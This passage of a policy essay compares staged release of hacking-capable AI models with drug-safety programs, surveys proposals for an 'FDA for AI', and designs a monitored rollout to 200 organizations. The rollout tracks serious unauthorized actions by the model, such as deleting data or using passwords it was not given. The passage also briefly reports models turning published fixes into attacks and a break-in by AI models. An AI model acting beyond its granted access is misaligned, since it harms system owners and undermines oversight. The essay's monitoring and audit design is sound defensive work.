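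A five-month head start is useful only if defenders repair software during that time. If they fix 5% of the remaining flaws each month, 77% will be left after five months. Doubling the head start to ten months would leave 60%, but tripling the repair rate to 15% would leave 44% after five. In the first results from Glasswing, maintainers had patched 75 of 530 reported flaws after six weeks, which suggests that repairs deserve at least as much effort as extending the restriction.

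Users also have to receive the fixes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped. It turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Attackers can therefore use a published fix to find a vulnerability before most users are protected.

Some experts doubt that the head start mattered much. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He expected more security incidents but no new kinds, and saw little sign of unusual damage more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed within weeks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert still largely defends his view but admits he is nervous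 about it.

A weakness in his evidence is that attackers got GLM-5.3 after defenders had spent almost five months using Mythos to search for flaws. A mild effect in September would therefore not show what the same abilities would have done in April. Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the break-in by OpenAI's models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes such systems can stop many more attacks, but a critic in the same article replies that hospitals cannot adapt in a week, as criminals do.

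Substitutes weaken the case for long restrictions more than any other difference between AI models and drugs. There is still a case for short ones, since a few months can be enough to repair the most important software.

### Records and withdrawal

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can count every query, read suspicious ones and cut off a user within minutes. No drug company can monitor and stop use this way. The lenalidomide program, for example, records that a pharmacy dispensed 28 capsules, but not who took them.

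AI models can also be withdrawn much faster than drugs. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* recounts that after the government's order on June 12, Anthropic said it had to "abruptly disable" two models for all customers. Natalizumab's makers suspended sales quickly in 2005 but could not take back doses that patients had already received.

These abilities strengthen the case for restricted release because they make mistakes easier to correct. A developer can give a doubtful applicant trial access, monitor it closely and withdraw it if needed. But turning off a model does not erase an attack program it has already written or a list of flaws somebody has copied.

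A developer gives up these abilities when it publishes a model's weights. AISI notes that users can remove the safeguards, copy the model and run it where nobody can monitor them. Z.ai's two-week delay was a staged release of a kind. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners evaluated the model before Z.ai released the weights under a permissive license. FDA can tighten a program years after approving a drug, but Z.ai could not restrict copies people had already downloaded. Publishing weights therefore calls for much stronger evidence than admitting another 1,000 customers.

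### Arguments over an "FDA for AI"

Proposals for an "FDA for AI" usually concern approval before release, which is a broader power than restricting who can use a product. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a regulator making a company test its product, then using the results to decide whether the company can go ahead. The power to require tests and the power to withhold approval reinforce each other. Companies test carefully because they cannot sell without good results, and they try to keep the regulator's trust because they will need approval for their next product.

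One argument is that FDA oversight works for drugs because the agency can identify the product and its maker, verify that the tests took place, and measure well-known harms, such as liver damage, in large samples. Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. Testers may fail to anticipate the harms that matter, just as banks' stress tests before 2008 did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Regulators may also overlook small or foreign developers.

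Even with drugs, the FDA has trouble getting evidence once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had made 85 commitments to do further studies. Five years later, the makers had fulfilled 26. AI developers face far less oversight, and many do not want to share information about their models.

These doubts apply more strongly to a single decision before launch than to a restricted release. A regulator needs to know a model's dangers before approving it for everyone, and a restricted release can reveal some of them. Carpenter and Ezell recommend learning from lighter rules first. The 1906 drug law did not let the US government block a new medicine before it went on sale. The government gained that power in the 1930s, and Congress did not require proof of effectiveness until 1962. Carpenter and Ezell add that this gradual approach could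 fail if the world cannot easily recover from the first severe harm caused by AI. Their worry about enforcement is more serious now that foreign companies publish the weights of powerful models.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) is more favorable to an approval gate. It draws on interviews with 20 experts and mainly examines the FDA's rules for the riskiest medical devices. The institute argues that general-purpose AI models are at least as novel and complex as those devices, and could do as much harm. It therefore concludes that developers should have to prove a model is safe enough, rather than the public having to prove it dangerous. It also wants outside auditors to test models, researchers to have access to them, and companies to report near misses and suspend models that cause harm.

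The institute acknowledges that this could entrench large companies, because small ones may be unable to afford the tests. It also warns that the FDA assesses devices for narrow uses, so its methods may miss the unexpected abilities of a general model. Experience with drugs supports the institute's preference for outside checks, since manufacturers' reports on fentanyl and clozapine were often incomplete or wrong. That experience gives less support to the idea that a thorough review before launch can find most unknown harms, because doctors discovered many drug harms after launch.

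AI Now Institute takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. The main lesson it draws from FDA is that the agency made companies produce information they would not otherwise have collected. A regulator has the most power before a product reaches the market, when the company still needs its permission, and much less afterward. FDA's five years of requests to the fentanyl manufacturers fit this pattern. AI Now also notes that doctors and insurers can refuse a bad drug even if FDA approves it, but AI has no equally developed second check.

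A staged release can preserve some of this early power. If a developer wants to expand from 200 customers to 2,000 and cannot do so without a study's results, it has a strong reason to finish the study, and much less reason once the model is on general sale. AI Now thinks that FDA-style review is easiest for specific uses of AI and that testing a general model for every possible harm may be impossible. That is a reason to approve a model first for a defined purpose, such as repairing an organization's own software.

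In *Check Before Launch*, Mike Sexton (2026) of the think tank Third Way argues that Congress should make review compulsory, because a voluntary system lets companies withdraw and leaves the White House to improvise when something goes wrong. Under his plan, an evaluator would judge each frontier model before launch, and trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first. Decisions to block or release a model would be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. The plan resembles what Anthropic did with Glasswing, except that its rules would bind every developer releasing a frontier model in the United States.

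Sexton considers two possible evaluators. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that already tests models. He wants Congress to raise its budget from $15 million to at least $100 million. CAISI could use classified information, but a president could abuse its power to block a release. The other is a set of licensed private auditors, as in the proposed FRONTIER Act. They would be further from political pressure, but AI companies would pay them, and Sexton warns that they could approve models without proper scrutiny. He also notes that the bill does not require anyone to decide before launch whether to block a model.

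The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes giving a government agency this power. Its strongest argument is that an agency that decides which models are safe can favor established companies or punish those the president dislikes. The danger is greater for AI than for most products because people use AI to produce speech. Cato considers the withdrawal of Fable 5 an example, since nobody outside the government knew what had made the model too dangerous or what would make it safe enough.

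Cato nevertheless regards the informal system of 2026 as worse in some respects than the FDA's. A formal process would at least tie decisions to specific risks, give public reasons and allow companies to appeal. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* adds that every model has weaknesses that need repair, and that companies will delay useful models if any weakness can trigger an unexplained ban.

Cato and Third Way agree that Congress should replace improvised decisions with a law and clear standards. They disagree about whether compulsory review would prevent enough harm to justify the risk of abuse. The history of drug regulation supports part of each case. The FDA learned more when it could demand evidence, but Celgene's refusal to sell samples to Mylan shows that safety rules can give a company a pretext for holding back a competitor. Whether a government or a developer runs it, a system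 of restricted releases needs a way to obtain evidence and safeguards against the misuse of safety rules.

### Rules from the drug record

Before a release begins, developers should state what harm they want to prevent and how they will measure it. When the FDA could not tell whether its program for long-acting opioids had reduced addiction and deaths, it changed the goal to educating health workers. An AI developer that promised to prevent attacks could likewise end up counting completed training courses instead. The natalizumab researchers set a better example by settling their definitions before they saw which patients had developed the brain infection.

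The next step is to find out what happened after each use. The clozapine program asked doctors about roughly 709 patients who might have been harmed and learned the outcomes of only seven. An AI developer's logs don't show what happens after a conversation ends. If a customer uses a model to attack a system in what it says is an authorized test, the developer should later ask who owned the system, whether the owner had agreed, and whether anyone fixed the flaws.

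A program's own records should also be checked against data its participants do not control. In the fentanyl program, about nine in ten prescribers knew the main safety rule, but insurance claims suggested that about half of patients did not meet it. For an AI model, the outside data could come from the owners of tested systems, firms that investigate break-ins, and public records of software flaws.

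Rules have little effect if nobody enforces them. The fentanyl manufacturers could expel prescribers, but their annual reports over four years did not mention expelling any. A rule can also be too disruptive to enforce. FDA never enforced the shared clozapine program's rule on recent blood counts, because doing so might have cut off half the patients. A developer should therefore choose rules it is willing to enforce, and start with penalties short of expulsion, such as suspending one team's access.

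The people who approve customers should not earn more by approving them. Insys paid its sales staff according to the value of prescriptions while it helped run the program meant to stop unsafe ones. AI companies earn money from heavy use, so their vetting staff should report to someone outside sales, and account managers should not be able to reverse a rejection.

Independent researchers need access to the data as well. Outsiders can check the natalizumab analysis only if Biogen cooperates. Researchers at Duke University reexamined a disputed trial of rosiglitazone, and their findings helped persuade FDA to lift its restrictions on the drug. AI developers could let approved researchers analyze records on secure computers without copying customers' secrets.

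Finally, a restriction should come with conditions for ending it. In 1997, FDA's advisers recommended letting clozapine patients stop blood tests after a year, but the monitoring program lasted until 2025. A restriction on an AI model can lose its purpose much sooner, because an open-weight model may offer the same abilities within months.

### A release to 200 organizations

Suppose a developer gives a model with strong hacking skills to 200 organizations and wants to expand to 2,000 if all goes well. The first group has 10,000 users, who together start a million sessions a month. A session is one task the model works on from start to finish. The numbers below are illustrative, but a real developer should publish its own before release.

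The developer names two harms in advance. The first is a serious unauthorized action by the model, such as deleting data or using a password it wasn't given. The second is an attack on a system without its owner's permission. The developer also tracks outsiders' access to the model, missing reports and the repair of flaws.

| Measure | Check | Expand if | Pause if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious unauthorized actions by the model | Automated review of a million sessions, with staff confirming each case | At most one case | Ten cases, or one that seriously harms an outsider |
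| Attacks without permission | Outside auditors contact system owners for 40 randomly chosen organizations | No cases | Cases at three organizations |
| Use by unapproved people | 30 staged attempts using borrowed accounts | Monitoring catches all 30 within a day | A real outsider has access for more than a week |
| Missing reports on authorized attacks | Compare reports with logged sessions | Customers file 95% within 30 days | Customers file fewer than 80% |
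| Repair of serious flaws | Auditors retest a sample | Owners have fixed 80% of flaws reported 60 days ago | Owners have fixed fewer than half; only new scans stop |

The limit for the first measure is 1 unauthorized action in 100,000 sessions. The developer's review may miss some cases, so the developer secretly adds 100 invented ones to the records to test it. If the review catches 60 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 50%.

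If the review confirms one case in a million sessions, the 95% upper bound is about 4.7 detectable cases. If the review detects half of all cases, the upper bound on the total is about 9.5, just under the limit of 10. A model that misbehaves once per million sessions on average would have about a 91% chance of passing, while one that misbehaves 10 times per million would have a 4% chance. If the review finds two to nine cases, the release stays at its current size while the developer fixes the model, and then the count starts again.

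The audit of 40 organizations is less exact. If 13 of the 200 were breaking the rules, a random sample of 40 would have a 5% chance of including none of them. A clean audit is therefore good evidence against widespread abuse, but could easily miss one or two offenders. If auditors find an offender, the developer suspends that organization immediately and audits more of the others.

Anthropic learned about the unauthorized use of Mythos Preview from a tip, and the 30 staged attempts test the weakness behind that use. If monitoring catches all 30, it probably misses fewer than 1 in 10 similar attempts. Real intruders may behave differently, so the testers should change their methods between rounds.

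The developer can also measure the benefit of access. It randomly chooses 100 organizations to start immediately, and the other 100 start eight weeks later, with exceptions for any that face an urgent threat. If organizations typically take 40 days to repair a serious flaw, with a standard deviation of 20 days, comparing the two groups would give about an 80% chance of detecting an eight-day improvement.

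The developer keeps encrypted records for a year, rather than Anthropic's usual 30 days, so that it can investigate delayed harm. An outside institution holds one of the keys, so the developer cannot browse customers' work without a recorded reason. Some customers will refuse these terms, and the developer should report how many, because those who accept may be more careful than those who refuse.

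Passing every test would justify expansion to 2,000 vetted organizations, but not release to the public. The first 200 include few if any criminals, and a problem that affects 1 organization in 200 would have a 37% chance of affecting none of them. Before a public release, the developer would need outside red teams to attack the safeguards for a fixed number of hours, with the results published whether or not the attacks succeed.

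The restriction expires after six months unless an outside panel finds specific evidence for extending it. The panel also meets within 30 days if an open-weight model matches the restricted one on a hacking test chosen in advance. The developer might still block the most dangerous requests after that, but once attackers can download a comparable model, making defenders wait for the restricted one would protect very few people.
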